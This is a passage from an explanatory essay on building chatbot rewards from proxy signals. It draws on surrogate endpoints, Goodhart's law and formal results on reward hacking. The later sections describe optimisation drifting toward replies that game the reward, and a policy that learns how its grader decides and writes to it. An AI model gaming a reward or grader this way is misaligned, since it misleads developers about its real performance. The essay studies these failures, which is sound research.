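| Share of pairs on which all three agree | 37% | 100% |
| How often their unanimous choice is correct | 93% | 70% |
| How often a human label matches it | 71% | 60% |

The last row is lower than the one above it because the human labels are only 75% accurate. With 300 labelled pairs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 71% from 60%. This assumes the labellers' errors are unrelated to the cue. If people also mistake length for quality, their labels will match the proxies more often, which will hide part of the problem.

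High agreement among the proxies doesn't prove that they are copies, because three perfect proxies would also always agree. A weak-supervision method that assumes independence would estimate from the 100% agreement that the proxies are always right. Since the human labels match the proxies 60% of the time, it would then estimate that people are 60% accurate instead of 75%.

*Language Models in the Loop* points out that programmed heuristics can share biases more systematically than human annotators do. Some methods therefore model the dependence between sources as well as their accuracy, which requires the developer to get the dependencies right.

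### Anchoring behaviour to explicit feedback

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) studied how much clicks, replies and other behaviours on Twitter indicate about whether a user values a notification. Value can't be observed directly, so they chose an anchor, a strong form of explicit feedback whose meaning they were willing to assume. They used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who presses it values the notification.

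The method also needs three assumptions about the anchor. Pressing the button must give information about value whatever else the user did, and it must not cause the other behaviours. Once a user has pressed it, the behaviours that led up to it must give no further information about value.

An invented example shows how the anchor calibrates other signals. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 2% of all notifications. Since only people who don't value a notification press the button, they press it 4% of the time. If they are equally likely to press it whether or not they share the tweet, and 0.4% of all people who share a tweet press the button, then 0.4/4, or 10%, of those who share didn't value the notification. The probability that someone who shares a tweet valued the notification is therefore 0.90.

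If 5% of the people who open a notification press the button, the same calculation implies that 125% (5/4) of them didn't value it, so the probability of value is −0.25. This impossible result arises because opening does affect the chance of pressing. People often open a tweet to find out what it is before they reject it.

Milli and colleagues got impossible results of this kind from three days of real data on interactions with recommended notifications. They compared three models of how the behaviours depend on one another. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour. The researchers assumed a starting probability of 0.50 and replaced negative estimates with zero.

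| Behaviour | All behaviours independent | Required steps linked | Opening and clicking also linked to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens it from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Clicks it inside the app | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Follows a link in the tweet | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replies | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The second model included only strict requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it, and still counted a click as a bad sign. The third model accounted for people who open a tweet before they press the button, and the estimates became plausible.

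In that model, the effect of a behaviour can also depend on its context. Spending a long time in the app raised the estimate to 0.906 when the user had come in through the notification, but the estimate was only 0.641 when the user was already in the app. A plain weighted sum would add the same amount in both cases.

The ordering is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The researchers estimated how often people open notifications they don't value by using notifications Twitter had sent at random and assuming that nobody valued any of them. They also revised the model after seeing implausible results, then judged it by whether its results were plausible. They suggest comparing the estimates with user surveys but don't report doing so.

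*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) uses a simpler version of anchoring. It treats the "love" reaction on shared links as the measure of value and rates every other behaviour by its correlation with that reaction. A platform could use survey answers as the measure instead.

A thumbs-down button would be an unreliable anchor for a chatbot because users press it to complain about justified refusals. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favourite" button for a similar reason, since people used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations politely.

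### Adding scores to a reward model

Combining the signals in the reward itself requires choosing their weights. Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to ranked responses, and Meta tried two fixed values for its reaction predictor. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardAgent, which adds automatic checks to a reward model's score, as Mu and colleagues did, but sets every weight to 1. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplies the human-preference part.

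A language model called the router reads the prompt and decides which checks to run. One check compares two responses, finds the factual claims where they differ, and gives each response a score of 0 or 1. The other writes and runs a small program for each precise constraint in the prompt, such as a word limit, and returns the share of these constraints that the response meets.

As in the laptop example, equal weights don't mean equal influence, because the balance depends on how widely ArmoRM's scores spread.

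On three tests of whether a scorer picks the right response from a pair, ArmoRM alone averaged 56.5%. RewardAgent, which combines ArmoRM with checks run by GPT-4o mini, averaged 72.5%. Some of that gain could come from adding a second model, so the researchers also tested a version in which GPT-4o mini scored each response directly instead of running the checks. They also tested ideal routing, which always ran only the relevant check.

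| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM and a plain score from GPT-4o mini | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| The same with ideal routing | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |
| RewardAgent with smaller open models | 66.4% | 52.9% | 66.9% |
| The same with ideal routing | 79.5% | 73.1% | 68.5% |

The checks account for most of the gain, but a weak router can lose much of it. With the smaller models, ideal routing raised the JudgeBench score by 20 points. The default factual check relies on the language model's own knowledge rather than on documents. Adding a search engine lowered the overall average from 72.5% to 70.3%, possibly because some results were irrelevant.

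These tests favour RewardAgent by design. The researchers chose two of them because they contain pairs that differ in factual correctness, and built IFBench from responses that meet or break the constraints in a prompt. Better scores show that the checks detect what they were meant to, but not that people prefer the responses RewardAgent picks.

Peng and colleagues also used DPO to train two policies from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Both used the same 20,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. The policies differed only in whether ArmoRM or RewardAgent chose the best and worst response to each prompt.

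| Test | Starting model | Pairs chosen by ArmoRM | Pairs chosen by RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| MT-Bench (general quality, out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices made the policy worse at trivia, and RewardAgent's added checks prevented that. The two policies were almost equal on MT-Bench, where a language model judges general quality. With an existing set of responses from other models, the differences were smaller, and RewardAgent's policy did slightly worse on three of seven tests. No human raters compared the policies' responses.

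Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, extract the rules for their reward from preference data instead of writing them. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, explains why the preferred response in each of 256 pairs is better. It then turns its explanations into rules and merges the duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of the original number. During training, a smaller model checks each response against every rule, and the reward is

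R = r_RM + 10 × (share of rules met) − 7.5 − KL penalty.

The constant 7.5 doesn't affect what the policy learns. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards with the group's average, so the constant cancels out. The factor of 10 does affect learning, because it sets how much the rules count relative to the reward model.

All the policies started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used the same reward model. The first column of results below comes from GPT-4o's judgments, and the other two come from AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. The middle column adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses.

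| Training reward | Wins against starting model | AlpacaEval wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length | The same, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 75.9% | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Reward model only, tuned to control length | 75.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| AutoRule without the instruction to be concise | 74.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| AutoRule without that instruction or the factor of 10 | 75.7% | 14.5% | 17.8% |

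The instruction in the fourth row is separate from the extracted rules. Wang and Xiong used it to make the checking model accept a response only if it was concise and met the rule. Without this instruction, the length-adjusted score is no better than the best baseline's, so the extracted rules alone don't explain the headline gain. The unadjusted score, however, rises to 21.6%, presumably because the responses get longer and the judge scores longer responses higher.

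GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for both the reward model and the rules, so this is not a comparison with human-only training either. If GPT-4 wrongly favours some trait, both parts of the reward can inherit the same error.

The rules also overlap. Wang and Xiong extracted a second set from expert human judgements and compared the two sets. Even the most distinctive rule produced the same result as some rule in the other set 75.6% of the time, and the closest pairs matched 96% of the time. Rules that most responses pass will often match anyway, so these figures overstate the duplication. But a simple average still gives extra weight to any quality that several rules describe in different words.

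### Multiplying and gating

When signals are added together, a high score on one can compensate for a very low score on another, and multiplying them prevents this. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a reward for open-ended questions by multiplying a response's length, its lack of repetition and its relevance to the question. A long response with almost no relevance therefore gets almost no reward. For questions with a definite answer, they replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types, and the researchers agreed with 83 of the 100 decisions they checked.

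Kim and Seo found that multiplying the parts of the reward worked better than adding them. They judged success with a separate reward model trained on AI feedback, so the finding doesn't rest on human judgement. None of the parts they multiplied came from human labels.

When a human-label score is multiplied by the proxies, adding a constant to it can change the order of the responses. For the three laptop responses, multiplying the human-label score by the sum of the proxies gives 0.90 × 2.25 = 2.03 for A, 0.40 × 2.47 = 0.99 for B and 0.10 × 1.90 = 0.19 for C. Shrinking the human-label scores to a third of their size changed the order under addition, but it doesn't under multiplication. However, the human-label scores have no natural zero, and adding 5 to all of them makes the totals 13.28 for A and 13.34 for B, which puts B first.

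The shop could instead use a gate, counting the proxies only when the human-label score is at least 0.50. A would keep its 3.15, while B would get 0.40 and C 0.10. The gate is very sensitive to errors near the threshold. If the reward model overrated B by 0.11, B would pass and its total would jump from 0.40 to 2.98. The shop could also reverse the gate, counting the human-label score only if a response passes certain rules. This suits requirements that helpfulness should never outweigh, such as not revealing another customer's address.

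### Sending hard cases to people

A developer who can afford only a few human labels wants them where they will change the most. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for this. For each kind of feedback it computes the expected information gain, which is the average of

log [ P(c | r) / P(c) ]

over the rewards the robot considers possible and the answers the person might give. The developer asks for the kind with the highest value, after subtracting its cost if people's time is expensive. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining the reward.

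Developers can use the same formula to choose which pairs of responses to send to a labeller. Suppose again that a human label is 75% accurate. If the automatic signals give B a 0.50 chance of being better, a label provides 0.19 bits of information. If they give B a 0.95 chance, a label provides 0.04 bits, about a fifth as much. Sending the uncertain pairs to people is therefore a better use of money, provided that the probabilities from the automatic signals are well calibrated.

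Correlated proxies undermine that condition. When three 70% proxies agree, a developer who assumes they are independent puts the chance that they are right at 0.93 and estimates that a human label would add 0.05 bits of information. If the proxies are copies of one another, the chance is 0.70 and the label would add 0.16 bits, about three times as much. The system would therefore send labellers elsewhere and leave its most overconfident judgements unchecked. To catch this error, the developer has to use part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen pairs, including those on which every proxy agrees.

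## When can a proxy stand in for what people want?

A developer who calibrates proxies against human labels assumes that the labels measure what people want. "What people want" has at least five meanings that can conflict. Suppose the laptop customer's machine is faulty, but she hasn't said so.

| Kind of intent | Meaning | For the laptop customer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal request | What her words ask for | Whether she can return an opened laptop after 20 days |
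| Momentary preference | What she would pick on the spot | A quick, friendly yes |
| Considered preference | What she would pick with the facts and time to think | An accurate answer that covers faulty goods |
| Interest | What is good for her, whether or not she asks for it | A working laptop or her money back |
| Developer's policy | What the company wants the assistant to do | A polite refusal and an offer of repair |

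*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers several such goals and finds problems with each. An assistant that follows instructions too literally gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can rest on false beliefs. Revealed preferences, inferred from what people do, can be for things that harm them or for controlling how others live. These preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have learned to expect little may ask for little.

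What people want is hard to infer from their behaviour. Many different sets of wants would produce the same actions, and everyday choices provide little evidence about what people would want in rare situations such as emergencies.

Each signal is good evidence of some kinds of intent and poor evidence of others.

| Signal | Best evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Re-prompt | An unmet request or momentary preference | Interest, if the user can't spot a wrong answer |
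| Knowledge-base consistency | None of the five directly, though accurate facts usually serve her interest | Whether she wanted those facts |
| Rule adherence | The developer's policy, or the literal request if the rules come from the prompt | Considered preference and interest |
| Labeller's choice | What a labeller thinks a user would want, given the developer's instructions | Anything that depends on facts only the user knows |
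| User's immediate rating | Momentary preference | Interest |
| User's answer to a later survey | Considered preference | Harm she hasn't noticed |

Human labels are imperfect evidence of what people want, too. A labeller judging an answer about a customer's faulty laptop doesn't own the laptop and won't have to rely on the answer. She has to guess what the customer would want, and she can guess wrong, as the OpenAI annotators who favoured a US hotline did. The developer's instructions also influence her guess.

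Even a perfect record of people's preferences might be the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things but can't replace them. It also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. For example, a labeller may pick the better-written of two refusals without thinking that the assistant should have refused.

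### Why correlation isn't enough

Medical researchers face the same problem when the outcome they care about is slow or expensive to measure. They often use a surrogate endpoint, an easier measurement that stands in for the outcome. For example, they may measure tumour growth instead of deaths from cancer.

Irregular heartbeats once seemed a good surrogate for death from heart disease, because patients who had more of them were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. A randomised trial tested three of these drugs in patients who had survived a heart attack, but the researchers stopped testing two of them, flecainide and encainide, because too many patients taking them had died. The final count, reported in the medical research digest Journal Watch, was that 63 of the 755 patients taking those two drugs had died after an average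 of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The heartbeat measure predicted which patients would die, but it didn't register what the drugs did to their chances. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had proposed a strict definition that separates these two properties. A measure is a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. In a simplified form that ignores timing, with S for the surrogate, Y for the outcome and X for the treatment, his main criterion is

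P(Y | S, X) = P(Y | S).

A surrogate must carry some information about the outcome. The main criterion is that once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must add no information about the outcome. The heart drugs violated this criterion. Patients who took them had fewer irregular beats but did not die less often, as they would have if the risk of death had depended only on irregular beats.

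Whether a measure can stand in for an outcome depends on which treatments a researcher is comparing. Prentice points out that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, the re-prompt rate might be a fair surrogate for satisfaction when two versions of a chatbot differ only in how often they misread a request. It would be a poor one if users were also more willing to try again with one version than with the other.

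Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the worst case the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe three ways in which a favourable surrogate can mislead like this. All of them could happen to a chatbot:

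- The treatment also harms the outcome by another route. For example, a new version answers more clearly but discourages complaints and invents more facts.
- Something else drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Users with easy questions re-prompt less and are happier, so the two go together even if preventing a re-prompt makes nobody happier.
- The treatment affects different people in different ways. It might save re-prompts for users who were already satisfied while giving worse answers to everyone else.

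### Half the re-prompts and fewer satisfied users

An invented example shows how badly a proxy can mislead. A company releases a new version of its chatbot, and re-prompts fall from 30% of conversations to 15%. With the old version, as in the earlier Bayes calculation, 60% of users were satisfied. Satisfied users still re-prompt 10% of the time, but the rate among dissatisfied users has dropped from 60% to 20% because they have begun to give up.

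| Out of 100 users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, re-prompt | 6 | 5 |
| Satisfied, silent | 54 | 45 |
| Dissatisfied, re-prompt | 24 | 10 |
| Dissatisfied, silent | 16 | 40 |
| Total satisfied | 60 | 50 |
| Total re-prompts | 30 | 15 |

The company sees only the last row. If s is the share of satisfied users and both groups re-prompt at their old rates, then

re-prompt rate = 0.1s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.6 − 0.5s.

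A rate of 15% would then mean that 90% of users are satisfied, when the true figure has fallen by ten points to 50%.

The company might not notice the problem from its logs. Silent users are more likely to be satisfied than users who re-prompt in both the old version (77% against 20%) and the new one (53% against 33%), so an analyst who checked only whether silence still correlates with satisfaction would find that it does.

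*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox, and these conditions show where the proxy fails. In this case, the surrogate is silence, the outcome is satisfaction and the treatment is the new version.

| Condition | Silence and satisfaction | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A better surrogate goes with a better outcome | Silent users are more often satisfied, in both versions | Yes |
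| The treatment doesn't worsen the surrogate | Silence rises from 70% to 85% | Yes |
| At any given level of the surrogate, the treatment doesn't worsen the outcome | Among silent users, satisfaction falls from 77% to 53% | No |

The company can check the first two conditions fairly easily, but the last requires asking silent users whether they got what they needed. Surveying 100 randomly chosen silent users from each version would be enough, because the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points and the true difference is 24. Getting answers from people who have given up on the product is harder, since they may ignore the survey too.

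A proxy that passes the test for one release may still fail it for the next. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial designers, calls Prentice's criterion conceptually important but of limited practical use. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues favour evidence from many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, which is a tougher standard than correlation between individuals. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses cancer trials, proposed surrogates usually predict outcomes for individual patients but more rarely predict the effects of treatments.

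A chatbot company could collect such evidence from its past product tests, recording how much each change moved the re-prompt rate and how much it moved satisfaction in a survey. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show how to use these data to estimate the probability that the two effects will have opposite signs in the next test. That probability can be substantial when the effects are usually small, even if they are strongly correlated. Many changes to an established chatbot probably have small effects, so a strong historical correlation would be only limited reassurance.

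### A written reward as evidence of intent

Written rules also depend on context, because their authors write them with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, an approach that Jeon and colleagues later extended to other kinds of feedback.

In the 2017 example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her original maps, so the robot can't infer from her choice that she doesn't mind lava.

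The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they planned for:

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β × V(w, w*)).

Here w is the written reward, w* is the true one, and V is the average true reward that a robot following w would earn in those planned situations. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. An exact calculation requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward Alice might have written, so the researchers approximate it.

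Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act on these probabilities by drawing a sample of candidate reward functions and choosing the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Maximising the average of the candidates would ignore the robot's uncertainty.

The shop's rules show the difference. Their author tested them on conversations in which every reply tried to answer the customer, so two intentions fit the tests equally well: "follow these rules" and "follow these rules, and answer the question". Under the first, the polite goodbye scores 1.00 and response A, which answers the customer and offers a repair, scores 0.80. Suppose that under the second, the goodbye scores 0 and A still scores 0.80. The worst-case scores are then 0 for the goodbye and 0.80 for A, so a cautious assistant picks A, even though the goodbye scores higher under the written rules.

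The researchers tested inverse reward design on simulated grid maps. The maps the designer planned for were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the new maps included 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. The method also helped against a simple form of reward hacking, in which one of two sensors registered lava as the target. The robot went to targets that both sensors identified.

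Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. For inverse reward design, inference was harder because the robot's behaviour now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw observations. The method had to infer both a reward that matched this behaviour and how uncertain to be about that reward. The same difficulty could arise with language models, where a grader often turns a response into a few yes-or-no verdicts before the reward is calculated.

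Other limits make the method hard to apply to a chatbot. It assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and the experiments used only simple weighted sums of features. It also makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, good or bad, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. No human designers took part in the tests, and the model of designers' mistakes is simple and ignores systematic bias.

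Despite these limits, it helps to record the situations that a rule's author had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) goes further by having designers write a separate reward for each situation, then combining these rewards as evidence of what the designer intended. A shop, for example, could write separate rules for returns, complaints and greetings. But even perfect inference would recover only the designer's intent, including any policy of refusing refunds for faulty laptops.

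### When people do what they don't want

Inferring what users want from their actions has a different weakness, because people often act against their considered preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who sees the empty bowl and refills it may not be helping the guest, though refilling a salad bowl would probably be fine.

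Their model of an online platform gives each user two selves. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever the current one tempts it. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The researchers count the thoughtful self's preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

- q is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue.
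- v is the average value of an item while the thoughtful self is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

A visit has two phases. The thoughtful self first enjoys an average of 1/(1 − q) items, gaining v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self continues for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs the user W. If she visits at all, then

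average items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She foresees how visits will go on average and stays away if the net value would be negative. The table applies these formulas to invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average items | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
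| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The changes in the second and third rows both raise the average visit from 5 items to 6, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more tempting, use climbs until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the level that maximises use leaves the user with a net value of zero.

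Temptation isn't always bad, because tempting content may also be more valuable. If v = 1.5 + 0.8p, the user's net value rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.50. It then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.86, where use is again highest.

The platform in this model tries to make users happy, and it fails because it assumes that they do what they want, not because it is greedy. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. Treating the thoughtful self as the real one is also a moral judgement, and someone who enjoys wasting an evening might reject it.

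A chatbot could create the same problem by ending every response with a tempting offer, such as showing ten more laptop accessories. A developer who labels related follow-ups as engagement, as Peng and colleagues do, would count the user's reply in the response's favour. Whether that label is right depends on why the user replied, which may not be clear from the message.

### What users know and annotators don't

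In the model, longer visits do mean happier users when p is zero and only q varies, so behaviour can be a useful signal. Many uses of a chatbot may be close to that case. For example, few people are tempted to keep asking about a returns policy.

Users also know things that no annotator can. The laptop customer knows that her machine is faulty, and when she writes "no, I mean the laptop is faulty", the developer learns of a need that her first message left out. A programmer finds out whether the suggested code runs, while an annotator may only have read it. Customers who keep objecting to a written policy can show the developer that it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* grants that behaviour has practical advantages too, since a system can observe it and respond in real time.

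Users can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, and some praise a model for complying with requests it should have declined. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues more broadly that satisfying users' preferences can harm other people, for example by spreading misinformation. Neither users' behaviour nor their considered preferences would show that harm.

So the disagreement is partly about which use of a chatbot people have in mind. What users do should be most informative when they can soon test an answer and have a reason to come back if it fails, as with code. Trained experts should be better judges when a wrong answer looks just like a right one, as with much medical advice.

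A developer can test this for a particular product by collecting conversations in which annotators' labels and user behaviour point to opposite judgments of a response. The developer can then find out which was right by asking users a week later, checking whether the shop resolved the problem, or having an independent expert review the answer. If behaviour was right in 120 of 200 such cases, or 60%, that would be nearly three standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The choice of check matters because a survey measures what users prefer on reflection, while a resolved problem is closer to what is in their interest.

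Such a test covers only responses the current model already gives. To learn whether training on behaviour helps, the developer would have to train one policy with the behavioural signal and one without, randomly assign users to them, and measure the same later outcomes for all users, including those who never wrote back.

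## Why does optimising a combined reward lead away from intent?

Training changes which responses a policy writes, so a combined reward has to work on responses nobody has seen yet as well as on current ones. Suppose the shop trains its assistant on the sum of the three proxies and the human-label score. After a while, the assistant starts answering the laptop question with a new kind of reply, Response D, which lists nineteen true facts about the shop, none useful to the customer, and ends with a warm farewell.

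| Response | Knowledge-base consistency | Rule adherence | No re-prompt | Score from human labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: says no, offers a repair | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 3.15 |
| B: recites twelve policy facts | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 2.87 |
| C: says a polite goodbye | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| D: recites nineteen facts, says goodbye | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 3.20 |

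D beats A by 0.05, so further training on this total will favour it.

### Why the old weights fail on D

The shop gave every score a weight of 1. If w is the weight on the human-label score, A beats B when 2.25 + 0.90w is more than 2.47 + 0.40w, which means w must be above 0.44. Both beat C at any positive weight. Every weight above 0.44 therefore puts the original three responses in the right order, so the shop can't use those three to choose between 0.5, 1 and 2. A beats D only when w is above 1.09.

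The original responses also didn't show what happens when two proxies are high together. B had the facts but often led to another question, while C prevented the question but had no facts. D combines the facts with the farewell, and it leads A by 0.60 on the proxies, compared with B's lead of 0.22.

The shop could raise w to 1.2, which puts A ahead by 3.33 to 3.27. Training would then favour any reply that does slightly better on the proxies. A reply with a proxy sum of 2.95 and the same human-label score of 0.35 would total 3.37. Since no proxy can exceed 1, a weight of 1.4 is enough to keep every reply with a human-label score of 0.35 below A. But at that weight, a reply with perfect proxy scores beats A with a human-label score of only 0.37, and the reward model's estimate of that score can easily be wrong by 0.02.

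### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, claimed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause such regularities to collapse.

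**Regressional.** Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. If the shop's knowledge-base checker sometimes accepts a false claim at random, the best-scoring of 100 replies is probably both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero:

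expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When reply quality and scoring error have equal variances, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. A higher score still predicts a better reply, so this regressional error can't explain why training would make replies worse.

**Extremal error** can occur when a relationship that holds for ordinary replies fails at the extremes. A reply with three supported facts is probably more helpful than one with none. But if the shop scores consistency with Chen and colleagues' formula, S/(1 + T), a reply with nineteen supported facts gets 19/20, or 0.95, even though the last sixteen or so only hinder the customer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the sharp change in behaviour makes extremal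 error harder to anticipate than regressional error.

**Causal.** Customers who got what they needed have no reason to ask again, so silence correlates with satisfaction. But a farewell can also cause silence without satisfying the customer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades instead of teaching.

In the **adversarial** case, someone with their own goals manipulates the measure. If the shop pays its rule-writing team a bonus when the assistant follows the rules closely, the team may delete the rules that the assistant often fails to follow. Manheim and Garrabrant relate such cases to a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras.

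A policy could also be the adversary, by working out how a grader decides and writing its replies accordingly. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

D can win even if nobody is trying to deceive the shop. The idle facts are an extremal failure, and the farewell is a causal failure.

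### What the reward leaves out

Several formal results describe the assumptions under which such failures are possible or unavoidable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose reward covers only some of them. The person is better off with more of any attribute, but all of them draw on a limited resource. If the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resource to increase one the reward covers.

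This alone needn't cause the person unlimited loss, which requires two more conditions. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that gains elsewhere can't make up for endless losses on the omitted attributes.

Their worked example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (invented values), for a utility of 16, and the reward covers only the first two. Optimisation might first move all four to 5, a real improvement for the company that raises utility to 20. If no attribute can go below zero, optimisation ends at 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility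 of 14.1, less than at the start.

In the shop's case, the limited resource is the customer's attention, and D uses it up on unnecessary facts. The shop's combined reward partly reflects whether the reply answers the question, through the human-label score, but that score has too little weight to prevent replies like D. The theorem applies more directly to things that neither the labels nor the proxies capture, such as a fault the customer hasn't mentioned.

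Facts about a returns policy are a means to answering a question. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that rewarding a means even slightly can cause severe misalignment. In its example, the agent receives a large reward M for reaching the goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the agent gets more reward on average by staying at that stage forever. A single reply to a customer doesn't have this structure, so the theorem doesn't cover D, but it could apply to an assistant that receives a little reward for every turn it spends gathering information.

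### A correct ranking can still be hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. By this definition, the shop's reward was hackable before D appeared. If the human-label score is the true reward, one such pair is a policy that always writes B and a policy that writes A half the time and C the other half.

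| Policy | Average total | Average human-label score |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| Half A, half C | 2.58 | 0.50 |

The total ranks A, B and C correctly as single responses but puts these two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors are almost impossible to avoid. Their result applies to any set that includes every small variation on some policy, as the set of all policies does. A proxy is unhackable on such a set only if it ranks every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats them all as equal. The result also covers the set of nearly optimal policies, because it contains such variations too.

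With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. Suppose a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, and a robot must choose which rooms to clean. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen.

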